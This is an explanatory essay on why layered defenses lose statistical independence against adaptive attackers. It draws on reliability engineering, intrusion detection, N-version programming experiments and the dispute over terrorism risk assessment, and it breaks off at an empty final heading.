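# Why layered defenses lose independence against an adaptive adversary

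## Two pictures of how layered defenses fail

Defense in depth is the practice of protecting something with a series of measures, called layers, so that harm occurs only if every layer fails. For example, a burglar might have to get past a lock on the front door, an alarm in the hall and a safe upstairs to reach the jewelry in a house. Operators of nuclear plants, hospitals, airports, computer networks and AI models all rely on this practice.

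Estimating how often such a series will fail requires three more terms. A case (reliability engineers say "demand") is one event or attack that the layers have to stop, which for the house means one attempted burglary. A layer's miss rate is the probability that it fails to stop a case. This rate depends on the mix of cases, since the same lock might fail against 2 in 100 teenagers who try the handle and 60 in 100 burglars who bring tools. Two layers are statistically independent when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. If the layers are independent, the householder can multiply their miss rates, so that 20, 10 and 5 percent become one successful burglary per thousand attempts.

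Independence is a strong condition, and the house probably does not meet it, because a burglar who can pick the lock is more likely than most to know how to silence the alarm. An adaptive adversary, who uses what they know or learn about the layers to choose when and how to attack, makes the layers even less independent. For example, a burglar might watch the house, notice that the owners leave the alarm off on the day the cleaner comes, and break in on that day.

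Two pictures have shaped how specialists think about the failure of layered defenses. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed the Swiss cheese model to explain accidents. Three analysts at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin developed the kill chain to explain break-ins to computer networks. People also use the Swiss cheese model for security, where it fits less well.

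### The Swiss cheese model

Reason studied everyday slips before he turned to disasters. In *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) trace his Swiss cheese model to a sketch on a pub napkin in 1987. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew a row of overlapping planes, and Reason added holes. The planes came from the nuclear industry, where defense in depth was already standard. Rob Lee, who headed the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation in Canberra in the early 1990s, later contributed the cheese image.

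The first published versions date from 1990. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) started from disasters that included Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. By then, engineers had largely protected such systems against single failures, so an accident needed several causes, each necessary but none sufficient. He divided the human causes into two kinds. Active failures are errors and rule violations by front-line staff, such as pilots and control-room operators, and they cause harm immediately. Latent failures are decisions by designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff that may cause no harm for years, until a local event triggers their effects. As evidence, he cited an industry analysis of 180 event reports from nuclear plants, which listed 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8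 percent of them.

In that paper the planes stood for the parts of a whole organization: decision makers, line management, working conditions, productive activity and, last, defenses. Only the last plane held layers in the sense used here. Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, brought the picture closer to its familiar form. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, reproduces two drawings from it. The simpler one shows an arrow passing through holes in a row of slices, some due to active failures and some to latent conditions. The more detailed one puts the organization underneath the slices and includes a path from management decisions directly to the defenses, without any front-line error. Hopkins cites both space shuttle losses as examples of that path. By this time Reason wrote of latent "conditions" instead of latent failures, a change Wreathall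 had suggested because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake.

The best-known version of the Swiss cheese model appeared in a medical journal. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) simplified the model for doctors, with each defensive layer as a slice and each weakness as a hole. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. One slice is the convention for marking left and right on X-rays. Another is the rule that surgeon and patient sign the correct site when they first meet, and a third is a check of the record and the mark in the operating room.

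The holes in Reason's cheese slices keep opening, shutting and moving. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Active failures usually make short-lived holes, while latent conditions make long-lasting ones, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. Latent conditions also create the fatigue, time pressure and understaffing that make errors more likely.

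That second effect matters for independence because one latent condition can open holes in several slices at once. On an understaffed ward, the radiographer rushes the labels, the surgeon skips the signature and the nurse does not open the record. Reason's 1990 paper makes the same point about organizations. A weak training department can lead to high workload, ignorance of the system and poor motivation, each of which can produce many different unsafe acts. In his account of Chernobyl, the test plan required operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system, and the need to improvise in an unstable reactor later led them to remove the remaining defenses during the same test.

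Reason's drawing has no miss rates and no rule for combining them, so anyone who calculates with the slices has to supply both. In a 2006 remark that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, he conceded that no experiment could refute the model and added that he had never intended it as a scientific model of that kind.

Many users of the Swiss cheese model also attribute the alignment of holes to chance. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, explained to medical readers that the holes open and close at random and that harm follows when they happen to align. He took the model to emphasize randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". A guide that NHS Wales issued in December 2023 describes the holes as randomly placed and randomly sized. Reason himself, however, wrote in the 2000 article that mishaps are far from random and tend to recur in patterns, because the same circumstances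 provoke similar errors in different people.

The chance reading has some basis in Reason's own work. In 1990 he wrote that an isolated act in a well-protected system has a "vanishingly small" probability of penetrating all the defenses, and he gave random factors a large part in causing accidents. Neither point justifies multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, because random failures can still be dependent. The timing of a staff shortage on the ward is random, for example, but the shortage opens all three holes at once.

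Nancy Leveson objected in 2011 that the model assumes barriers are independent and holes line up partly at random. Hopkins answers that barriers are often not fully independent and that the model is not to blame for this. In his view, major accidents happen because barriers that people believed to be in place were missing, possibly for a small number of organizational reasons, and not because something extremely improbable occurred. This seems right as a reading of Reason, but it does little for someone who has only the drawing, in which the slices stand apart and nothing connects one hole to another. In a survey, Perneger showed the picture without its labels to health professionals who were comfortable with the model. According to Larouzee and Le Coze's summary, only about half recognized the arrow as a path toward an accident, and few thought of adding a barrier to make the system safer.

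Even when read correctly, Reason's model poses a further difficulty for security. The arrow in the drawing is a hazard, which has no aims and does not look for holes. Reason counted sabotage among the violations in his classification of unsafe acts, but neither the 1990 paper nor the 2000 article models a saboteur who studies the slices.

### The kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, put such a person at the center. Their attacker is an "advanced persistent threat", meaning a trained and well-funded group that pursues the same target for years, tries one intrusion after another and adjusts after each success or failure. The term "kill chain" comes from American military doctrine, where it names the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike. Planners call it a chain because a deficiency at any one step interrupts the whole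 process. Hutchins and colleagues applied the idea to intruders, who in their model must complete seven stages in order:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker picks targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference proceedings.
2. Weaponization: the attacker hides a remote-access program in an ordinary-looking file, together with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.
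3. Delivery: the file reaches the target by email, through a website or on a USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, usually through the flaw and sometimes because a user has fallen for a trick.
5. Installation: the program settles on the machine as a backdoor.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, which gives the attacker hands-on access.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker copies data, damages it or moves on to other machines.

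The stages are the attacker's tasks. The defender's layers are the measures against each stage, such as a mail filter at delivery or a software patch at exploitation.

Hutchins and colleagues derive their best-known claim from the order of the stages. They argue that a single working countermeasure breaks the chain, so the attacker has no inherent advantage. This is true for one attempt, given that the attacker cannot skip a stage. Over a campaign, however, the defender has to break the chain in every attempt, because the attacker needs only one to succeed. Hutchins and colleagues know this, and claim only that attackers' costs go up if defenders add countermeasures faster than attackers change their methods. Attackers need to reuse tools and servers to keep intrusions economical, and defenders can recognize each reused item.

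The model does favor the defender in one respect, because an attacker who must complete seven tasks has seven chances to be detected. Hutchins and colleagues list a means of detection for every stage, including website traffic analysis during reconnaissance, alert employees during delivery, and audit logs when the intruder accesses the data. Seven is a generous count, since attackers normally build the weapon on their own machines and defenders can examine it only when it arrives. Even so, an intruder who gets past the first layer must still complete other tasks where defenders may detect them.

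The paper's main example is three attempts to break into Lockheed Martin in March 2009. On March 3 five employees received an email about an aerospace conference with a PDF attached. The PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe's software that Adobe had announced but not yet patched. Analysts took the file apart and recorded the sender's address, the encryption key, the installer, the backdoor and the address of the control server. A second email came the next day with a new subject and new recipients but the same sender and tools, and the defenders blocked it. On March 23 the attackers changed far more, using a new sender, new recipients, a PowerPoint file about celebrities without makeup, and an exploit unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders. But they kept the installer, the backdoor, the encryption method and an internet address from the second attempt, and the defenders stopped the email at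 delivery even though no patch could have blocked the exploit.

This case demonstrates the mechanism well but is thin evidence of how often it works, because Lockheed Martin's own staff selected the case and it includes only attempts they noticed. The company came closer to missing a later intrusion, in 2011, when an intruder was inside the network with valid credentials and staff at first mistook the activity for that of a new colleague in the department. The later stages did give the defenders another chance, but "we almost missed it," the company's director of cybersecurity said in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013).

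### Side by side

| | Swiss cheese model | Kill chain |
|---|---|---|
| What moves through the layers | A hazard without aims | An attacker who must finish seven stages in order |
| Why gaps line up | Active failures meet latent conditions, some of which open holes in several slices; in many users' version, chance | The attacker looks for a gap at each stage |
| What happens after a failed attempt | The hazard stays as it was; staff may learn from the near miss | The attacker adjusts and tries again; defenders study the attempt and add countermeasures |
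| Number that a reader is likely to calculate | The chance that every slice has a hole at the same moment | The chance that at least one stage stops or exposes the attacker |

The two numbers in the last row are more closely related than they look, because the chance that at least one stage catches the attacker equals one minus the chance that every stage misses. If defenders have an even chance of noticing the intruder at each of the seven stages, multiplying the chances of a miss gives them a better than 99 percent chance of catching the intruder at least once. This figure assumes that the stages are independent, as does the thousand-to-one estimate for the house. The 99 percent figure does not hold against an intruder who logs in with valid credentials, because that intruder looks ordinary at several stages at once.

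## How safety engineers calculate the reliability of layers

Safety engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots routinely multiply miss rates, as the householder did to get one successful burglary per thousand attempts. They call the method layer of protection analysis, and several companies developed it separately in the 1990s. Before then, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the loudest or most persistent person in the room sometimes decided how many layers a plant needed.

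### Layer of protection analysis

An analyst considers one cause and one consequence at a time. Suppose a ship is pumping petrol into a storage tank when the gauge that shows the level sticks, and the danger is that petrol runs over the top. The analyst takes four steps:

1. Estimate how often the starting event happens. The gauge might stick during a delivery once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year.
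2. List the layers that could prevent the overflow, and cross out any that depend on the gauge or on each other.
3. Give each remaining layer a probability of failure on demand, which is the engineers' name for its miss rate.
4. Multiply the starting frequency by all of these probabilities, and compare the result with the frequency that the company is willing to tolerate.

Suppose three layers survive the second step: a separate alarm that prompts an operator to stop the delivery, a valve that closes automatically, and a switch that cuts off the ship's pumps. If each has a miss rate of 0.01, the chance that all three fail is

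0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Since the gauge sticks once in ten years, the depot can expect one overflow from this cause every ten million years.

That figure is approximate. *LOPA*, a short introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), explains that the method uses order-of-magnitude estimates. If one miss rate is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the answer. A mistake about whether the layers are independent can cause a much larger error.

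### How the method handles dependence

The second step is safety engineers' main protection against this. A layer counts only if it is effective (it can stop the overflow by itself), independent (it works whatever caused the event and whichever other layers have failed) and auditable (the company can check that it still works). If two safeguards depend on each other, the analyst may count only one. Primatech, a safety consultancy, suggests counting the one with the higher miss rate to be cautious.

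*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a 2009 report by the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group, applies the rules to petrol tanks. An operator who spots an overflow does not count as a separate layer if they can stop it only by closing a valve that belongs to another layer. The group also warned that emergency vehicles and switchgear might ignite the petrol vapor, so analysts cannot treat the chance of ignition as independent of the overflow.

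After an overfilled tank led to the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, depot operators sent analyses of their protection layers to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them. Many failed to show, as LOPA requires, that the layers were independent, often because two layers appeared to use the same level sensor or the same controller.

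One company's study listed a failure of the automatic tank gauge as a starting event, then counted the gauge's own high-level alarm as a layer with a miss rate of 0.3. The alarm fails whenever the gauge does, so its miss rate for that event should have been 1. As a result, the study understated the frequency of an overflow from this cause by more than a factor of three.

The same problem affected estimates of how many people an explosion would harm. Analysts multiplied the chance that somebody would be nearby by the chance that a person would die, and often justified low values for both by citing the small number of staff on site. Chambers and colleagues objected that analysts can count low staffing only once.

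A careful reviewer can find these errors in applying the method. But the rules themselves also have a limitation, because a safeguard either counts as fully independent or does not count at all. The depot's alarm, valve and pump switch might have separate sensors and wiring but still rely on the same maintenance crew.

### The beta factor

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several layers fail. For example, a technician who misreads the manual might set all three of the depot's sensors too high. Engineers often estimate the effect of such causes with a single number, beta, the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a shared cause. In the simplest version of the model, a shared cause always disables every layer at once.

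Suppose beta is 0.05 and each of the depot's three layers still has a miss rate of 0.01. The calculation now has two parts:

- Shared causes disable all three layers with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.
- Separate causes disable any one layer with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, and all three with probability 0.0095³, or about 0.0000009.

The total is about 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times the earlier answer. An overflow from this cause should happen about once every 20,000 years, instead of once every ten million. Almost all of that risk comes from the 5 percent of failures that the layers share.

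The model also changes the value of adding layers:

| Layers, each with a miss rate of 0.01 | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if beta is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 |

The third layer reduces the risk a little and the fourth hardly at all. But halving beta would roughly halve the risk, so a second maintenance crew might help the depot more than a fourth layer.

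The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. The model suits identical components, such as three pumps of the same make, better than different ones, such as an alarm, a valve and a switch. It also exaggerates the problem if some shared causes disable only two of the three layers. Still, even a small beta makes the one-in-a-million figure indefensible.

### The covariance formula

Beta gives the size of the shared failures but not their origin. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, use a more general formula, which reliability researchers had developed for software. Their example is a computer network with two intrusion detectors, A and B, where an attack succeeds in going unnoticed only if both miss it:

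P(A and B both miss) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

The terms have the following meanings:

- θA(x) is the probability that detector A misses one particular attack, x. The description of x includes the conditions at the time, such as how much traffic the network was carrying. θB(x) is the same probability for detector B.
- QA is the average of θA(x) over all attacks, with common attacks weighted more heavily than rare ones. In other words, it is A's miss rate for that mix of attacks. QB is B's miss rate.
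- cov(θA, θB) is the covariance of the two functions. It is positive if the attacks that A tends to miss are also the ones that B tends to miss, and negative if A tends to miss the attacks that B catches.

To derive the formula, Littlewood and Strigini assume that the detectors fail independently on any single attack x, so the chance that both miss it is θA(x) × θB(x). They then average this product over all attacks, which gives the right-hand side because the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance.

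Two detectors' misses can be independent on each attack but correlated across all attacks. Suppose that 1 attack in 50 arrives during very heavy traffic, and that each detector independently misses half of those attacks and catches all others. Each detector then has a miss rate of 0.01, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000. But both detectors miss the same attack in a quarter of the heavy-traffic cases, so the true joint miss rate is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The covariance of the misses is 0.0049, which is 49 times the product of the miss rates.

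The two detectors in this example might come from different companies, run on different machines and share no faults, but they still fail together because the same cases are hard for both. If A misses an attack, the attack must have come during heavy traffic, so the chance that B also misses it is 50 percent instead of 1 percent. A third detector of the same kind would reduce the joint miss rate only to 1 in 400. Littlewood and Strigini report that in the standard models of separately built systems, any remaining common influence, even just receiving the same inputs, makes the systems' failures positively correlated.

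The beta-factor model is an extreme case of this, in which the technician's mistake at the depot raises every layer's miss probability to 1.

Covariance can also be negative, in which case the layers together miss fewer attacks than independent layers would. Suppose that half of all attacks use stolen passwords and half use malicious files. Detector A misses 2 percent of the password attacks and 18 percent of the file attacks, and detector B's rates are reversed. Each misses 10 percent of attacks on average, so if they were independent, both would miss 1 percent. If they fail independently within each type, both actually miss 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36 percent. Littlewood and Strigini cite an experiment on ways of finding software faults in which combined procedures did better than independence would predict. Engineers can aim for this by choosing layers with different weaknesses.

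Nobody can measure θA(x) for every possible attack, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack. If at least one detector has a constant miss rate within each type, the analyst can multiply the detectors' miss rates within each type and add up the results, as in the password example. But when they wrote, most published tests of intrusion detectors gave only an average over all attacks. If each detector misses 10 percent of attacks on average, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent.

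### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known experiment on independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on the same input and takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. For a long time, people used it mostly in safety-critical systems because it was expensive, but programmers have started experimenting with it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

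The case for multi-version programming depended on the versions failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that they would not, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. They tested the assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and gave each one 15 sets of sample data for debugging. Every program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. This produced 27 versions, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

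Knight and Leveson ran all 27 student programs on one million randomly generated inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program, which had passed several million tests. Six of the student programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 percent of the time. But failures coincided far more often than they would have if the programs failed independently, and on some inputs eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

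Voting still greatly reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 700 per million for single versions and 40 per million for three-version systems, which fail when at least two versions do. If the same programs had failed independently, the three-version rate would have been below 2 per million, so the actual rate was at least 20 times what multiplication would suggest.

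Some of the coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the inputs linked these failures. Two programmers could make different mistakes that both caused failures on the same difficult input, just as heavy traffic could make two detectors fail for different reasons.

### The dispute over the result

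Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students attacked the study for several years. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise instead of a disciplined development process, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six versions in six programming languages. Its programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

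Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, while independence concerns failures on the same input. Their own experiment had shown that different faults can cause programs to fail on the same input, and the UCLA team had not published a test of independence. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that their students' programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, single versions failed on 27 percent of inputs and three-version systems on 20 percent, although Knight and Leveson conceded that the inputs may have been deliberately difficult.

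In a NASA project, programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions by a method close to UCLA's. Researchers ran these on 921,000 inputs and found that they also did not fail independently. John Kelly, one of the former students who had criticized the original experiment, was among the researchers who reached this conclusion. It was the strongest evidence against the critics, who had reasonably argued that a better process might produce fewer shared failures. Voting again reduced the average failure rate, from 6 per thousand for single versions to 0.2 per thousand for systems of three.

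Neither experiment rules out that separately written programs can fail independently. But an engineer who wants to multiply their failure rates has to show that the programs do fail independently, and for very reliable systems this may be impossible. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software requires. In the depot example, an engineer would need many millions of trials to check a joint miss rate of one in a million.

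### A limit that does not require independence

Engineers who know only the individual miss rates can still put an upper limit on the joint miss rate. For a fixed mix of cases,

P(A and B both miss) ≤ the smaller of QA and QB

Any case that gets past every layer has also got past the best one, so the joint miss rate cannot be higher than the best layer's own miss rate. For the depot, whose three layers each have a miss rate of 0.01, the chance that all three fail is at most 1 in 100. This bound is 20 times the beta-factor estimate and 10,000 times the estimate from multiplying the three miss rates, but it requires no assumption about what the layers share.

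Using miss rates for each type of case can give a much lower limit on the joint miss rate. Littlewood and Strigini take the better layer's miss rate within each type and then average over the types. In the password and file example, A misses only 2 percent of the password attacks and B only 2 percent of the file attacks, so the joint miss rate cannot exceed 2 percent, even if the failures within each type overlap as much as possible. The overall averages give a limit of 10 percent.

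The miss rates have to describe the layers as they work together. If the depot's operator watches the level less closely after the company installs an automatic valve, the alarm's old miss rate is out of date. The rates also have to describe the cases the layers will face, and an attacker can change the mix of cases.

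## What changes when the attacker chooses the case

Every miss rate is an average over a mix of cases. When an engineer tests a mail filter on last month's messages, the measured rate leaves out any kind of message that nobody sent that month. If accidents produce the cases, next month's mix will probably resemble last month's. But an attacker can choose to send only the kind of message that the filter handles worst. Littlewood and Strigini note in their discussion of intrusion detectors that attackers control the mix of attacks.

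### The average and the worst case

Suppose a mail system has two filters, A and B, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. There are 100 equally common types of attack. For 99 of them, each filter misses 0.1 percent of attacks. For the last type, A misses 90 percent and B misses 80 percent. Within each type, the filters fail independently.

- A's miss rate is (99 × 0.001 + 0.9) / 100, or about 1 percent. B's is (99 × 0.001 + 0.8) / 100, or about 0.9 percent.
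- Multiplying these two averages gives a joint miss rate of about 0.00009, or 9 successful attacks in 100,000.
- The true joint miss rate on a random mix is (99 × 0.001 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.8) / 100, or about 0.0072. That is 720 successful attacks in 100,000.
- An attacker who sends only the last type succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 72,000 times in 100,000.

Both filters are weak against the same type of attack, so the true success rate of random attacks is 80 times the product of the filters' average miss rates. The covariance formula corrects for this shared weakness. An attacker who chooses the type raises the success rate by another factor of 100, which the formula does not capture if the engineer applies it to the old mix. The rule that the joint miss rate cannot exceed the better layer's own miss rate also depends on the mix. That limit is 0.9 percent for the random mix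 but 80 percent against an attacker who sends only the last type.

In the notation of the covariance formula, the chance that both filters miss a particular attack x is θA(x) × θB(x). An engineer who expects random cases needs the average of this product. A defender who faces an adaptive adversary needs its maximum:

max θA(x) × θB(x), over all attacks x that the attacker can find and use

The last condition matters as much as the filters. If no attacker knows that the hundredth type exists, or none has the skill to produce it, the maximum is only one in a million.

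An attacker also gains nothing by choosing the case when all cases are equally hard. If each filter missed a random 1 percent of every type, each of the 100 types would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The danger comes from variation between cases, which an overall average hides. In the original example, a tester reporting only the overall result could truthfully write that the filters stop 99.3 percent of attacks.

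### Independent layers still let some cases through

An attacker can reliably get past two filters even when their errors are statistically independent. Suppose that an attacker can send 10,000 different messages, and that each filter always gives the same verdict on the same message. Filters A and B each miss 100 of the messages, and exactly one message gets past both. If messages arrive at random, the filters' errors are independent, because the joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000 equals the product of the individual miss rates, 0.01 × 0.01. But an attacker who has the one message that both filters miss gets through every time.

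If two independent filters each miss some messages, at least one message can get past both. Otherwise, the joint miss rate would be zero instead of 1 in 10,000, and the filters would be negatively correlated. The same is true of any number of independent layers that each miss something.

More layers make these cases rarer, but the number of possible attacks may be enormous. An email with two possible wordings in each of 20 places has about a million versions. If 1 in 10,000 gets past both filters, the attacker has about 100 usable versions. A third independent filter that misses 1 percent of them would leave about one, but an attacker who varies the wording in 30 places would have about a thousand.

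Two filters protect the defender by making it hard to find a version of the attack that gets past both. An attacker who tries random versions needs about 10,000 attempts on average, and fewer if the failures reveal anything useful.

### Displacement

A defender who learns which route attackers prefer will naturally strengthen it. Suppose that burglars who try a house's front door succeed 60 percent of the time, and those who try the back window succeed 50 percent of the time. In the past, nine burglars in ten tried the door. The householder can afford one of three improvements:

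| Improvement | Success at the door | Success at the window | Average if nine in ten still try the door | Success of a burglar who picks the easier route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 59% | 60% |
| Much stronger door | 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 50% |
| Bars on the window | 60% | 5% | 54.5% | 60% |
| Some work on both | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A burglar who sees the stronger door can go around to the window and succeed there half the time. This switch from a strengthened route to another is called displacement. The stronger door still helps, because the burglar's best chance falls from 60 to 50 percent and some burglars may give up. But it looks best by far only if the householder assumes that burglars will keep to their old habits. The householder cannot use the old nine-in-ten figure to predict the benefit, because strengthening the door changes that figure.

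Past success rates can mislead in a less obvious way. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, invented records of two kinds of attack by two groups of attackers:

| | Successful A attacks | Successful B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
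| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B attacks are easier for both groups, but their overall success rate is low only because ordinary attackers made nearly all of them. A defender who cannot tell the groups apart sees only the bottom row, in which A attacks look four times as likely to succeed as B attacks. If the defender blocks A and everyone switches to B, with each group keeping its success rate on B, the share of all attacks that succeed rises from 29 percent to about 49 percent.

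Brown and Cox made up the numbers, so the example proves only that this reversal can happen. The 91 percent figure also comes from just 11 attacks, and elite attackers may have picked unusually easy ones. Still, the defender's records would look the same whether strengthening the defense against A helped or hurt.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

These problems caused a long argument about terrorism in the United States. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment in the 1970s for accidents at nuclear reactors. The analyst lists the sequences of events that could lead to harm, estimates the probability and consequences of each, and adds up the results. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the method to terrorism.

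In 2006 DHS completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths. The National Research Council of the US National Academies reviewed it at the department's request. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticized the assessment for mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and the way it modeled terrorists' behavior.

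*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' review, describes the event tree at the core of the model. The tree was a branching diagram with 17 stages, including the choice of target, the choice of agent, production and possible discovery by the authorities. At each stage, experts gave a probability for every branch. These probabilities could depend on what had happened at earlier stages, so the analysts had not assumed independence. The reviewers objected that the model treated a terrorist's decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much harm the attack would do.

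In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, written for a wider audience, five members of the review committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) applied the method to September 11. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of airliners as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

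Parnell and colleagues are right that terrorists do not draw their plans at random. They pick the plan they expect to serve their aims best, so more promising plans should be more probable. The analogy is weaker than this principle, because any one plan among millions has a small probability beforehand, and a risk assessment is supposed to add the plans together.

Cox (2008) had already criticized a simpler formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the resulting loss. Cox argued that such methods may not direct money to where it reduces risk most. One reason, which he and Brown restated in 2011, is that the formula leaves out correlations among the three terms, which can reverse a ranking.

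The house whose owners leave the alarm off on the cleaner's day shows how this can happen. Suppose the cleaner comes once a week, and a break-in succeeds 90 percent of the time on that day and 6 percent of the time on any other day. The house's vulnerability averages 18 percent over the week, but it is 90 percent for a burglar who waits for the cleaner's day. The formula gives the right answer if "vulnerability" means the chance of success on the days when burglars come. But that chance depends on how patient the burglar is, so nobody can work it out by studying only the house. Brown and Cox make the same point with an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some threshold.

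They also describe how an attacker who learns an estimate can make it wrong or make it come true. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defenders will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult. The third becomes the most likely attack, so the ranking is wrong. If the attacker instead tries whatever the experts rank first, any ranking would come true, even a random one. Keeping the ranking secret would prevent both outcomes, but the defender still would not know what the attacker knows.

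In May 2008 two of the method's defenders, Army analyst Barry Ezell and University of Southern California professor Detlof von Winterfeldt, accepted much of this in a note for DHS answering a draft of the review. They acknowledged that attack probabilities change with the defense and are by far the hardest part of the calculation. But they argued that analysts can often judge which of two attacks is more likely, even without putting a number on either. For example, an attack with radioactive material is probably more likely than one with a nuclear bomb, because it is easier. They recommended that analysts start from the current defenses and reassess the probabilities whenever those defenses change.

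Ezell and von Winterfeldt also reported a poll of seven experts on risk and decisions. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for analyzing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about using these methods alone and wanted to add others. The poll is modest evidence for the 2006 assessment, since the experts may not have known it and several had published probabilistic analyses of terrorism.

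In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) repeated the claim that provoked Brown and Cox. They wrote that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different in this respect from natural disasters or engineering failures. When Brown and Cox objected, Ezell replied that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) pointed out in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take into account knowledge that only the terrorists have.

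Both sides accept that attack probabilities depend on the defense, and both would revise them after it changes. They disagree mainly about whether experts can supply the new numbers. The defenders expect that they can. The critics doubt it, citing Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasts as evidence that expert predictions of such events are slightly worse than random guesses. They also quote an evaluation of a crisis-warning system that the US military's research agency funded. Simple models nearly reached the system's accuracy targets by relying on what had happened in the previous period, but a model that uses only that information misses every new conflict.

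Ezell also complained that Brown and Cox had offered only toy examples. That is a fair objection to their proposed alternative, which might not work on a problem with thousands of targets, but it doesn't rebut their criticism, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The examples don't show how often real estimates go wrong in this way or how much harm results.

*The Path Forward*, a separate National Academies review of DHS's methods, took a middle position. It recommended the framework Risk = f(T, V, C), provided that the department understood how complex each term is for terrorism. Writing f instead of multiplication signs at least allows the three terms to depend on each other.

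Littlewood and Strigini had earlier answered a more radical objection, that probability does not apply to deliberate acts. They argued that even when attacks are deliberate, attackers are uncertain about the system and defenders are uncertain about what attackers will do. They understood the probability of a single attack as a strength of belief. An analyst has plenty of data to support such a belief about vandalism by large crowds, but almost none about a single attack by a hostile government. Their argument justifies using probabilities for attacks, but not keeping them fixed when the defense changes.

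### Modeling the attacker's decision

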